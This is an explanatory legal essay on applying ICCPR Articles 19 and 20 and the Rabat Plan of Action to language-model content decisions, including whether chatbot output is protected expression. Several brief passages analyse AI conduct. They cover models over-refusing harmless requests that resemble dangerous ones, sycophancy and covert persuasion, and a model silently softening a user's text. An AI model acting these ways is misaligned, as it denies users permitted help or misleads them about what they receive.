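# Applying ICCPR Articles 19 and 20 and the Rabat Plan of Action to AI content decisions

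## What do Articles 19 and 20 and the Rabat Plan of Action require?

Article 19 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR), a United Nations human rights treaty from 1966, protects freedom of opinion and expression. Article 20 requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012 at a meeting of the UN human rights office, contains a six-factor test for distinguishing criminal incitement from speech that is only hateful or offensive.

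These texts are written for governments and courts. Since 2021, the Oversight Board has also applied them to social media posts, and in 2026 it applied them to language models, the AI systems that write text on request. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and the Board rules on content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A company that builds a language model has to decide what it will write, what it will refuse and what it will label. Whether the standards can help with those decisions depends first on what they require of states.

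### Article 19 and the three-part test

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, consists of eighteen experts whom the member states elect but who serve in a personal capacity. It interprets Article 19 in *General comment No. 34* (2011), the product of two years of debate and consultation. The treaty binds the states that joined it, while the comment is the Committee's view of what the treaty means and carries weight because of who wrote it. The Open Society Justice Initiative, in *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011), called the comment an authoritative interpretation but went too far in adding that it binds more than 165 countries.

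Article 19(1) protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and the Human Rights Committee allows no exception to it, even in a state of emergency. The right covers political, scientific, historic, moral and religious opinions, and includes the freedom to change one's mind. Nobody may coerce another person into holding or giving up an opinion, and the freedom to express an opinion includes the freedom not to express it.

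Article 19(2) protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ...", in speech, writing, print, art or any other medium a person chooses. People who look for or read information exercise this right, as authors do. The Committee's long list of protected expression includes political argument, journalism, teaching, art and religious discourse, as well as electronic and internet-based forms. Deeply offensive expression is also protected, and a state may restrict it only under the treaty's conditions.

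Those conditions are in Article 19(3), and lawyers usually call them the three-part test.

A restriction must first have a basis in law (legality), and religious or customary law does not qualify. The law must be public, and precise enough for people to know how to comply with it. It may not let officials suppress whatever they like, and it must give them enough guidance to distinguish the speech they may restrict from the speech they may not.

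The restriction must also serve one of these aims (legitimacy): the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts, even if it would justify limiting another right in the treaty. "Others" can mean a single person or the members of a religious or ethnic community. Public morals is the vaguest of these aims, and the Committee has tried to narrow it by insisting that a restriction on this ground may not rest on the principles of one tradition alone.

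Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It must be effective and the least intrusive of the effective measures, and the harm it does to expression must not outweigh the interest it protects. The state bears the burden of proof. It must describe the specific threat in the case at hand and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Speech about politicians and public institutions gets extra weight when proportionality is assessed. The Committee also warns that freedom of expression must remain the norm and restriction the exception.

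Two of the Committee's own examples illustrate the last condition, necessity. In *Ross v. Canada*, a schoolteacher had published material hostile to a religious community, and the authorities moved the teacher to a post outside the classroom. The Committee accepted this as necessary to protect children of that faith in the school district. The measure addressed the danger in the classroom and left the teacher employed. The other example, a ban on commercial advertising in one language to protect another community's language, fails the condition. Its aim may be acceptable, but if the government could protect that language without banning the other, for example by requiring shopkeepers to put both on their signs, the ban is unnecessary and breaches Article 19.

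A later case shows how specific a state's reasons may need to be. In *Katorzhevsky v. Belarus* (2023), which the University of Groningen's *Right to Freedom of Expression* reproduces in part, the courts fined the applicant for spreading extremist material after he shared a link on the social network VKontakte. On 10 November 2016, a Minsk court had declared everything on the source's page extremist. The article he shared appeared on 26 November, and no judge had assessed it, because the order automatically covered every post, including future ones. The Committee noted this and repeated from its general comment that restrictions should generally target particular content and that generic bans on sites are incompatible with Article 19(3).

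### Article 20 and its place beside Article 19

Article 19(3) permits restrictions on expression, while Article 20 requires them. Article 20's first paragraph concerns propaganda for war. It drew renewed attention after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the European Union suspended Russian state-sponsored broadcasters. The EU's General Court upheld the suspension as consistent with the ICCPR (Aswad, 2023, *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards*). The Rabat Plan deals with Article 20's second paragraph.

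Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to inciting discrimination, hostility or violence. Speech falls under this rule only if it both advocates such hatred and incites an audience to one of those three results, so expressing a hateful opinion is not enough by itself.

The treaty defines none of these words. The commonly used definitions come from the Camden Principles, which the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 drew up in 2009 and the Rabat experts recommended to legislators. "Hatred" and "hostility" mean "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote such hatred publicly. "Incitement" means statements about a national, racial or religious group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against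 its members. These definitions are demanding, but they are a proposal, and the Rabat text itself describes the Camden Principles as a progressive interpretation of international law.

Article 20(2) covers only national, racial and religious hatred. ARTICLE 19's *Tackling Hate* (2022) argues that states should read it as covering hatred on every ground of discrimination, because the Human Rights Committee recognises no hierarchy among them. That reading would add sex, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but the treaty's text does not include those grounds. The practical gap may be smaller than it looks, since a state can still ban incitement against women or gay people under Article 19(3). The treaty does not require such a ban, however, and the ban would have to pass the three-part test on its own merits.

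According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a ban that Article 20 requires must also meet the conditions of Article 19(3), including necessity, even though the treaty itself orders states to impose the ban. The Committee reasoned in the closing paragraphs of its general comment that all the speech Article 20 covers is also speech that a state could restrict under Article 19(3). Article 20 adds only that the state must respond by prohibiting the speech by law. Only to that extent is it the more specific rule that takes precedence (*lex specialis*).

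Article 20 requires a state to have a law against incitement, and Article 19(3) governs that law's wording, scope and penalties. A government therefore cannot defend a vague or sweeping hate speech law by pointing to its duty under Article 20. The Human Rights Committee also applies Article 19(3) to blasphemy laws and to laws that punish opinions about history.

Some states have not accepted the Article 20 duty in full. When they joined the treaty, they entered reservations, which are formal statements that exclude or modify a provision's effect for that state. The Rabat experts encouraged states to remove their reservations to the relevant human rights treaties. The Committee regards a reservation to Article 19(1) as incompatible with the purpose of the treaty. So the freedom applies more firmly and uniformly across countries than the ban does.

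### How the Rabat Plan came about

Article 20(2) left much for legislators and courts to work out. In 2011 the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) held expert workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago de Chile to compare how they had done so, following up a 2008 seminar on the links between Articles 19 and 20. The UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, noted that the workshops had revealed significant differences in national laws, court practice and policy. At a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, on 4 and 5 October 2012, experts drew the conclusions together and adopted the Plan. About 45 experts took part across the series, and more than 200 observers joined the debates. OHCHR launched the Plan publicly on 21 February 2013, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Launches the Rabat Plan of Action* (2013).

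The full text of the Rabat Plan is an appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The experts found that many countries had no law against incitement, while others had laws so vague that officials could use them against almost anyone. States often failed to prosecute people who actually incited hatred, while members of minorities were persecuted under laws supposedly meant to protect them. This is why much of the Plan is about keeping incitement laws narrow. The experts wanted blasphemy laws repealed, criminal penalties kept as a last resort, and more use of civil remedies such as damages, correction and a right of reply.

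They also asked states to keep three classes of expression apart:

- expression that amounts to a criminal offence;
- expression that is not criminal but may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions;
- expression that should attract no legal sanction, but still raises concern for tolerance, civility and respect for the rights of others.

Much ugly speech belongs in the last class. The Rabat Plan rules out punishing it and instead recommends education, intercultural dialogue and support for minority media. It also calls on political and religious leaders to speak out promptly against intolerance.

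### The six factors

To mark off the criminal class, the experts proposed a threshold test with six parts.

1. Context is the social and political situation at the time when someone made the statement and others spread it, since this affects both what the speaker meant and what the words were likely to cause.
2. The speaker factor concerns a person's or organisation's position in society, and in particular their standing with the audience they address.
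3. Intent means that the speaker must aim to incite the audience against the target group, so that negligence and even recklessness fall short.
4. Content and form cover what the speaker said and how, including how direct and provocative the statement was, its style, and the kind of argument it made.
5. Extent covers the reach of the speech: how public it was, through what medium and how often it went out, how many people it reached, and whether they had the means to act on it.
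6. Likelihood, including imminence, requires a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group, through a fairly direct causal link, although the harm itself need not have happened.

How the factors combine is less clear than later summaries suggest. The Plan presents them as a "six-part threshold test" but does not state outright that a statement must satisfy every part. Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) says explicitly that each of the six must be met before a statement amounts to a crime. The UN's guidance for its field offices, which the Carter Center reproduces, says the same and calls the result a high threshold. That reading suits the Plan's purpose but fits the factors themselves a little awkwardly. One can say that a speaker lacked intent or that harm was improbable, but it is harder to say what it would mean for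 a statement to fail on context. Context and speaker look more like evidence that a court uses to decide about intent and likelihood than like separate requirements. The Plan partly supports this view when it notes that context may bear directly on both intent and causation.

The six-factor test is also limited to separating criminal speech from everything less serious. The Rabat Plan offers no comparable list for distinguishing speech that may lead to a civil claim from speech that the law should leave alone, so a court has to fall back on the three-part test. Using the six factors to decide about lesser measures, such as taking down a post or declining to write one, therefore goes beyond their intended purpose, which may be reasonable but needs to be justified.

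### The legal standing of the Plan

Experts, rather than states, adopted the Rabat Plan, and it is not a treaty. Governments were invited as observers. The United Nations, in *Further UN initiatives to combat hate speech*, describes the plan as "key guidance" that complements international human rights law, which seems about right. The plan has influence because others have taken it up. A Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression has urged states to adopt its interpretations of the law, in a recommendation that the Carter Center quotes. A Council of Europe text on hate speech also refers to the plan's six-part test when it explains why some hate speech should be a crime.

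The Muscat Plan of Action, which the UN launched in June 2026, concerns how traditional and Indigenous leaders can help counter hate speech and prevent atrocity crimes. As the University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes it in *The Muscat Plan of Action*, the initiative does not address the legal threshold for incitement.

These materials differ in authority. The Covenant binds the states that joined it, subject to their reservations. General Comment 34 is the Committee's considered interpretation of the Covenant. The Rabat Plan is expert advice on applying one paragraph of the Covenant. Companies are not party to any of these, but they have a non-binding responsibility to respect human rights under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

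### Where AI content decisions happen

A court applying the Rabat test considers a finished statement and, usually, the person who made it. With a language model, decisions about content are made over several stages, most of which are complete before the user types a request.

The earliest stage is choosing the training data. A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and the developer, the company that trains the model, chooses what goes in. If the developer removes extremist forums, or has little material in some language, the model will handle certain subjects less well. The training data therefore affects the model's answers even when nobody has made a decision about a particular request.

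The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples and on ratings of its answers. This is mostly where the model learns to refuse requests, either openly or by evading the task. Because it learns this from examples, it can also refuse in cases the developer never considered, such as a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one.

Fine-tuning is normally guided by a written content policy, the developer's rules on what the model may produce. Part of the policy may be public, and part may be internal guidance for the people or programs that rate answers. The policy is the closest thing in the process to legislation, but a model does not consult it as a judge consults a statute, and its behaviour can be stricter or more permissive than the text.

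The deployer, the business that builds a product on the model, can then add a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user typically does not see. A company that sells a homework helper might tell the model to avoid party politics, while the same model in a newsroom tool could have the opposite instruction.

The filters come last. They are separate programs that check the request, the answer or both, and block what they classify as prohibited. A crude filter may block a historian who quotes a propaganda leaflet as readily as someone who wants to write a new one.

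If a user asks an AI model to summarize a racist pamphlet and it refuses, the refusal could come from fine-tuning, a system prompt or a filter, and the user usually can't tell which. This matters for the first condition of Article 19(3), that restrictions be "provided by law". A published content policy can at least be judged on whether it is clear and accessible, but behavior learned from several thousand rated examples has no text that anyone can read in advance.

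## Is text written by an AI model protected expression?

The three-part test in Article 19(3) limits how a state may restrict a chatbot's answers only if those answers fall under Article 19(2). In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), The Future of Free Speech acknowledged that Articles 19 and 20 were not drafted with chatbots in mind, but still used them as its benchmark for comparing chatbots' content policies because they are global and relatively robust.

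Article 19 gives rights to people, so a language model has no claim of its own. But a state that banned or altered the model's text could restrict the rights of the user who asks for the text and reads it, the user who passes it on as their own speech, or the developer. Article 19(2) supports the two users' claims much better than the developer's.

### The user who reads the answer

Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that Article 19 of the ICCPR protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including what generative AI produces. A government that wants to restrict this output must therefore meet the article's conditions for limiting the right. She adds that companies offering general-purpose AI services should respect freedom of expression too, although whether a company's refusal to generate content interferes with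 anyone's right is a separate question, because the treaty binds states.

The wording of Article 19(2) favours the chatbot user. "Seek" is a fair description of what someone does when they type a question into a chatbot, and "information" is broader than "speech". A seismograph reading informs people although nobody composed it to express anything. If a government hid earthquake readings from the public, it would be a poor defence to argue that the readings were not anyone's expression.

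The Human Rights Committee's general comment interprets Article 19(2) as including a right of access to records held by public bodies, whatever their source or form. Many of those records are measurements and automatic logs. This makes it hard to defend a narrower reading, under which people have a right to receive only what somebody has first expressed. That reading relies on the text of Article 19(2), which presents seeking and receiving information as part of "freedom of expression". The comment does not settle whether chatbot output is protected.

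This reading also has political support. *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026), written ahead of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July 2026, describes generative AI as at its core a technology of expression and access to information. As advocacy, it carries less weight than the treaty's wording.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

Most of the scholarly dispute concerns the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts have rarely addressed the question. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to face it, in 2025, was "not prepared" at an early stage of the case to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties then settled. Lyons thinks that many chatbot outputs are protected.

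Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that an AI model's output is not speech because nobody intends it. US courts have protected source code and a black armband worn to protest the Vietnam War, but in each case a person meant to convey something. Scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not protected, nor is paint accidentally spilled on a sheet of paper.

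A language model's output is, on this account, more like the spilled paint. The model predicts likely next words without awareness of what it is producing. Its developer influences the general kind of output but does not choose the particular sentence and could not have predicted it. The user's prompt makes some answers more likely but does not determine which one the model produces.

Atkinson and colleagues then argue that if a model's output is not speech, listeners have no free-speech right to hear it. A city that removes a rock from a park does not violate the freedom of speech of someone who found a profound message in the rock's shape. They limit the argument to large general-purpose models, and they allow that output may be speech where a developer directs the model to produce that particular output.

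In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib reaches a similar conclusion at an earlier step in the analysis. He argues that no one with speech rights is communicating when a chatbot answers. The developer built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including ones the developer would reject, and does not speak through it any more than parents speak through their child. The user is not the speaker because they wanted an answer they did not already have. The system itself has no constitutional rights. The company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of them is communicating through the output.

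Salib still gives readers of AI output some First Amendment protection. He places protected speech at the amendment's core and things that are useful for producing speech, including listening and tools such as loudspeakers, in an outer area. A law that restricts chatbot output would burden listeners and tool users, so it would have to pass a test, though a more lenient one than a law against a pamphlet would face. Atkinson and colleagues go further and conclude that users generally have a weak right to receive the output or none.

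Both articles raise concerns about how constitutional protections for speech could limit AI regulation. Salib wants governments to be able to stop AI systems from helping people make chemical weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and he expects that the strictest constitutional tests would weaken or defeat laws that do this. Atkinson and colleagues worry that courts might treat a licensing scheme for models as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) and mandatory transparency reports as compelled speech.

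### The reply from the listener's side

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in a 2023 essay that AI output counts as speech because of the rights of the people who would receive it, whether or not the AI company has rights of its own at stake, so there is no need to find a speaker. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) quotes and builds on their essay.

Bassini borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski that, for a reader, a government censoring a political novel written by an algorithm is as much of a problem as one censoring a novel by Tolstoy. He also cites *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case about a foreign speaker who had no First Amendment rights of his own. The rights at stake belonged to the Americans who had invited him to speak, although they lost.

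*Mandel* supports the idea that the speaker need not have rights, which Salib accepts, but it does not show that expression can be protected without a speaker, because the foreigner in that case was still a person with something to say. The censored novel is the better argument. Suppose someone reads an anonymous pamphlet about police corruption, learns a good deal from it, and later finds out that a machine wrote it. The discovery changes neither the truth of what they learned nor the government's motive for suppressing the pamphlet. Bassini prefers a similar justification, arguing that suspicion of government interference is just as warranted when the source is artificial.

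A model's lack of intention is a good reason to deny it rights, but a much weaker reason to take rights away from its readers. Atkinson and colleagues rely mostly on an analogy to a rock in a park to justify that second step. Unlike a rock, though, a model can give people a usable answer when they ask about the side effects of their medication.

Bassini also distinguishes coverage from protection. Output is covered if a restriction on it has to pass a free-speech test, and protected if the restriction fails that test. Even if chatbot output is covered, a state could apply its defamation law to it, or ban chatbots from school examinations, as long as it could justify the measure.

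### Which arguments carry over to the Covenant

Atkinson and colleagues argue from the premise that the First Amendment protects speech and "not the mere transmission of information". They give the examples of thermostats and smoke detectors, which transmit information without speaking. The premise may well be right about US law, but Article 19(2) expressly protects seeking and receiving information, so the premise does not hold under the Covenant, at least for readers.

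Salib's division into a core and a less protected outer area also belongs to US doctrine. Article 19(3) sets the same conditions for restricting the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas, and differences in importance matter only in assessing whether a restriction is proportionate.

Protecting AI-generated text as expression would interfere less with safety laws under the Covenant than under the US Constitution, so there is less reason to deny that protection. American courts presume that a law directed at the content of protected speech is invalid. Under Article 19(3) of the Covenant, national security and public order are legitimate aims for restricting expression, so a precise rule against giving out instructions for a nerve agent would have a good chance of being upheld if the state could show that it was necessary.

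The European arguments are closer to the Covenant, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas regardless of frontiers in nearly the same words, though without "seek". Bassini relies on *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), in which a Turkish court had blocked all of YouTube to stop access to ten pages. Several law professors complained, although the order was not aimed at them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they were victims and found a violation. Its judgments do not bind the Human Rights Committee, but the reasoning transfers fairly easily because it rests on what the professors could no longer read and watch, and Article 19(2) protects the same interest.

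### The user who passes the text on

Aswad also claims that the standard protects people's right to impart AI output when they share it as part of their own speech. This is easier to accept than her claim about readers. People have long expressed themselves in words that someone else wrote, such as when they sign petitions, recite prayers or deliver speeches that an assistant drafted. In *Katorzhevsky v. Belarus*, the Human Rights Committee examined a fine for sharing someone else's article as a restriction on the sharer's own freedom of expression.

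When a tenant sends the landlord a letter that a chatbot drafted, the tenant has already read it and decided that it is good enough to send. The objection that a prompt does not determine the output is therefore weak in this case, because it concerns the earlier moment when the model generated the text.

Cases are harder when no person reads the text before it goes out. The Council of Europe has tried to give some guidance on them. At its meeting of 3 to 5 December 2025, its steering committee for media and information society adopted a guidance note, *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Freedom of Expression* (2025), subject to editorial revision. The Ministers' Deputies, who act for the Council's Committee of Ministers, had the note on the agenda for their meeting of 8 April 2026, in the version published as *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom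 of Expression* (2026).

The note describes as "still debated" whether AI-assisted expression should get the same protection, and be subject to the same limits, as human expression. It proposes four criteria:

- whether a person's agency produced the expression, or whether the process was partly or fully automatic, for example through an AI agent that acts on its own;
- the design choices at each stage of building the system, the reasons for them and their effect on freedom of expression;
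- the substance of what the human is conveying, given that the output draws on the user's prompt and on earlier texts by other people;
- how the output relates to the human input, and whether it reflects, transforms or departs from what the user originally intended.

The note does not weight the criteria or set a threshold, and it says that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a generative AI case. The criteria do settle the easy cases. If someone dictates a complaint in Polish and has a model turn it into a formal letter in English, the agency and the substance are plainly theirs. If a campaigner sets up an agent to write and post comments under every local news story for a month without ever reading them, the campaigner exercises little agency, and nobody can tell how far the comments match what the campaigner thinks.

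Two of the criteria are more doubtful. The criterion about design choices would make the protection of a user's letter depend partly on how a company trained its model, which the user did not decide and usually cannot find out. The comparison with the user's original intent may be too strict, at least under the Covenant, because people often change their minds while writing. A user might ask for a defence of a new bypass, find the counterarguments in the draft more convincing, and publish those instead. The published text would depart entirely from the user's original intent but would still be the user's expression.

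The criteria also have limited importance, because output that fails all four still falls under Article 19. The campaigner may have a weak claim to be imparting those comments, but people who come across them can still rely on the right to receive information. A state would therefore need a justification for suppressing the comments, though it might find one more easily than if they had met the criteria.

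### The developer

The developer's claim to protection depends heavily on the legal system. US law gives companies broad protection for speech. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that online platforms make expressive choices when they select and order other people's posts. Salib reports that several scholars have argued that AI output is often the speech of the people who created the system or the company that owns it. The European Court of Human Rights has also allowed companies, particularly in the media, to rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

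The Covenant offers companies less, because the Human Rights Committee accepts complaints only from individuals. An editor or owner can argue that a measure against the firm violated their own rights, but the firm cannot complain in its own name.

Whichever treaty applies, it is also difficult to treat a model's output as its developer's expression. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out in *Of Slop and Swarms* that US cases on corporate speech treated corporations as vehicles for the expressive decisions of human beings, a premise that generative AI strains. Bassini likewise rejects attributing the output to the programmers, because the system can depart from what they put in. Atkinson and colleagues note that no large developer has presented its models' output as the company's speech, and that Google expressly tells users of a Gemini product not to attribute its suggestions to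 Google. A company that disowns its model's output when it defames someone is badly placed to claim that output as its own expression when a government regulates it.

Some text is the developer's own. If its staff write a fixed notice about how to register to vote and have the chatbot display it whenever someone asks, they are imparting information in the ordinary sense, as they are when they publish a content policy. A developer's decisions about which subjects its model should refuse are arguably editorial choices too. The analogy with *Moody* is reasonable, but it is an argument from US law. For the bulk of answers, which nobody at the company wrote or foresaw, Article 19(2) protects the developer mainly indirectly, because a state that may not keep the information from users will often have to let the company supply it.

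### What freedom of opinion adds

Freedom of opinion under Article 19(1), which allows no exceptions, is also relevant because chatbots can affect what people believe as well as what they know.

The Council of Europe identifies two ways this can happen. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and mirror their views, which can result from fine-tuning that rewards answers people like. The other is large-scale persuasion. A system that blends sources and detaches information from its author may make it harder for people to form independent opinions, and someone could exploit this to shift the views of whole groups. The note distinguishes "permissible persuasion" from "unacceptable manipulation" but does not define the boundary between them.

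That analysis rests on Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects the freedom to hold opinions and permits restrictions on the freedoms it covers. It cannot simply be applied to the Covenant, where the right to hold opinions is absolute and must therefore have a narrow scope. If every answer that changed someone's mind counted as interference with opinion, no government could justify allowing one. The same would be true of sermons, advertisements and newspaper columns, which Article 19(2) protects.

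Open argument is clearly not the coercion that the Human Rights Committee rules out. Manipulation falls between open argument and coercion, and a sensible test is whether the user could have noticed the influence and resisted it. A user can disagree with a chatbot that argues for vegetarianism when asked about dinner. If a government instructed a chatbot to secretly use stored information about a user's fears to steer their vote, there would be a strong case for a breach of Article 19(1). Sycophancy is less likely to breach Article 19(1), because a model that agrees with its user doesn't change their opinion. It does harm the quality and range of the information the user gets, which is a matter for Article 19(2).

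Freedom of opinion also protects users, who may ask chatbots questions they would not ask aloud. The Committee regards arresting or prosecuting someone for their opinions as a violation of Article 19(1). A state would therefore breach the article if it searched chat logs for disloyal citizens and punished them for the views it found, whether or not the chatbot's answers were anyone's speech.

### A ban on criticising the ruler

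Suppose a state forbids chatbots to produce any criticism of its president. Citizens may still criticise the president themselves.

Under Atkinson and colleagues' argument, the ban raises no free-speech problem for ordinary chatbot answers, because there is no speech for anyone to receive. Their theory would still protect a citizen who used those answers in her own article, but the government would control what she could find out from the chatbot before writing it. This uncomfortable result could plausibly arise, because the argument is meant to give governments more freedom to regulate output.

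Salib's position offers more protection against the ban. Because the ban burdens listening, the state would have to defend it, and he describes lawmakers' discretion as significant but not limitless. Bassini reports that Cass Sunstein considered a nearly identical example, a restriction on AI output critical of political majorities, and would presume it unconstitutional because it discriminates by viewpoint. Bassini would apply the same Article 10 test to the ban as to any other restriction on online speech.

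On Aswad's reading of the Covenant, the ban must pass the three-part test. It might meet the legality requirement if it were worded precisely, but "any criticism" is imprecise and could include an accurate summary of a court judgment against the president, or last year's unemployment figures. The state could cite protecting the president's reputation as its aim, but the ban would still fail on necessity. Under the Committee's general comment, heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and a defamation law with civil remedies would protect the president against false accusations while restricting far less expression. The ban also prohibits answers before anyone has seen them, much as the Minsk court's order in *Katorzhevsky* covered posts that did not yet exist.

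The user who reads the answers has the best claim against the ban. Someone who wanted a draft of a critical letter has lost a tool but can still write the letter without it, so the ban interferes less with their right to impart information. The developer could not file its own complaint with the Committee.

A narrower law that prohibited chatbots from inventing crimes and attributing them to real people, including the president, could well be lawful. Article 19(2) would still cover the output, but the law would protect the rights of others without restricting true reports or harsh opinions.

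The ban would be worst if it were secret. If the government privately ordered developers to make their models favourable to the president, a user who asked for the main objections to his economic policy might get a short, pleasant answer and conclude that there were none. The order would fail the test of legality because there would be no published law. It might also violate Article 19(1), depending on how far secretly omitting information counts as interfering with opinion. The argument for a violation would be stronger if the model also tailored its praise to what it had inferred about each user.

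## Why would a company follow rules written for states?

A company that trained its chatbot to flatter a country's president, without pressure from any government, would breach no treaty, although a government that ordered chatbots to do so would breach the Covenant. States have a duty to stop private firms from interfering with expression, but it is up to each government to act on that duty. Companies that apply Article 19 to themselves do so because of a set of UN principles, the arguments of a UN expert who promoted those principles, and the companies' own public promises.

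### How the standards reach companies

In June 2011, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, endorsed the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. Under Principle 11, every business should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm it is involved in, wherever it operates and whether or not the local government respects rights itself. Under Principle 12, these rights include the ones in the Covenant, and therefore those in Article 19. The principles create no new obligations in international law, and legal liability remains largely a matter for national law.

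Principle 19 is especially relevant to AI developers because other businesses build products on their models. Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on how it is involved in a harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to the harm, it should end its contribution and use its influence over others to reduce any harm that remains. If it is linked to the harm only through a business relationship, its response should depend on how much influence it has, how severe the harm is, and what would happen if it ended the relationship.

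Under Principle 23, a company facing a local law that conflicts with human rights should obey the law, but it should also honour human rights as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show what it did. For example, if a country forbids jokes about its king, a developer could block them only for users in that country.

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued for applying human rights standards to online speech. He considered the companies' role in public life a strong reason for them to adopt the Guiding Principles, and he also argued that doing so would serve their interests. A platform with users in a hundred countries cannot sensibly run on one country's law, and rules based on vague "community" values keep changing. A company that follows human rights standards consistently can also better resist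 a government that demands censorship.

In 2019 Kaye presented a second report to the United Nations, this time on hate speech. He accepted that companies do not have the obligations of governments, but argued that their impact requires them to consider the same kinds of questions. His example was Facebook's failure to deal with incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim community in Myanmar.

Facebook had already announced that it would look to international human rights standards when making some of its content decisions. In March 2021 the company, now called Meta, published a human rights policy that committed it to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The policy gave users and the Oversight Board a promise to hold the company to, though it did not make the ICCPR binding on Meta.

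### The three-part test for a company

Kaye asked companies to write the conditions of legality, legitimacy and necessity into their terms of service. Each condition needs some adjustment to fit a company.

Legality requires a state's rules to be public, precise and made by a proper authority through regular procedures. A company can publish precise rules too, but Kaye found that many did it badly. The Chinese messaging app WeChat prohibited anything objectionable in the company's own reasonable opinion. The large American platforms had hate speech rules so dense that they could confuse people, yet the rules did not define words such as "promotion" and "incitement". Kaye recommended that companies publish real decisions and detailed examples, so that a kind of case law would develop.

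Proper authority is harder for a company to supply, because its policy team is not a legislature. As substitutes, Kaye proposed public consultation and an independent "social media council" to hear complaints, modelled on the councils that handle complaints against newspapers. These would make the process more open, though the company would still write the rules. A model may also refuse requests that no written rule mentions, so an AI developer could publish examples of requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse, then measure how often the model departs from them.

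On legitimacy, Kaye told companies to use human rights law as their standard instead of their private interests. Read literally, this rules out commercial convenience, because Article 19(3) does not mention profits, advertisers or bad publicity. His 2019 report narrowed the aims further. He argued that companies are poorly placed to judge threats to national security and public order, so they should restrict hate speech on those grounds only when a state lawfully orders it. The main aim left to them is protecting the rights of others, which is broad. For example, a developer whose model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent can cite the potential victims' right to life without having to assess national security.

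Banning all commercial reasons would be unrealistic, though, since a company that sells a recipe assistant must be able to limit it to cooking. The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, accepts that platforms have a legitimate interest in designing and curating their services as they choose. Kaye left some room for this by letting companies consider their platform's size, structure and function when they assess necessity and proportionality.

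One reasonable distinction is between deciding what a product is for and taking sides on a subject it covers. A recipe assistant may decline to discuss elections at all. But if a general chatbot explains one party's tax plans and omits its rival's because those attract more complaints, it restricts information for a reason that Article 19(3) does not allow.

For necessity, companies have some advantage over states because they have more tools. A platform can label a post, slow its spread, stop its author from earning money on it or hide it in one country, all without deleting it. Kaye adopted three steps that Aswad had proposed:

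1. The company looks for ways to protect its aim without interfering with the speech at all.
2. It identifies the tool that intrudes least on speech.
3. It checks, and demonstrates, that the tool it chose actually works.

The company should also have to justify its choice publicly when an affected user asks.

Some of these tools make little sense for a private chat, which has no audience to limit. But a chatbot has other options besides refusing, such as adding context, asking what the text is for, or helping with part of the task. Suppose someone wants a leaflet against the extension of a mosque and asks the model to call the worshippers criminals. The model could write about parking and noise and tell the user that it has left out the accusation. Softening the leaflet without telling the user is less mild than it may seem, because users cannot object to a change, or make up for it, if they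 don't know about it.

### Criticisms of using human rights law

Douek calls her critique sympathetic. She wants principled limits on private power over speech, but she argues that human rights law is a poor practical guide in many, if not most, difficult cases. Her examples are hate speech and election interference. Two platforms could apply the necessity test to the same slur in good faith, and one might delete the post while the other labelled it.

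Kaye conceded in 2019 that applying UN standards to particular content would always raise difficult questions, but said that national laws do too. This is only partly convincing, because national courts eventually settle many hard questions for everyone in the country, and no court does this for companies that apply Article 19 voluntarily. The Article 19 test still excludes some results, such as a ban on criticising a president, and it requires a company to identify the harm and explain why a milder measure would not be enough. In a close case, however, a company should not claim that human rights law determined its answer.

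Another criticism concerns legitimacy. The Berkman Klein Center's *International Human Rights Law Is Not Enough to Fix Content Moderation’s Legitimacy Crisis* (2020) summarizes Brenda Dvoskin's argument, in which she doubts that human rights law would make content rules more legitimate. Douek worries that it could make companies look more legitimate than they are. Companies may have adopted the language of human rights so readily because they expect it to constrain them very little. She compares this to "bluewashing", in which firms use UN initiatives to distract from a poor record. Nobody can force a company to follow non-binding principles, and outsiders often lack the information to check whether it does.

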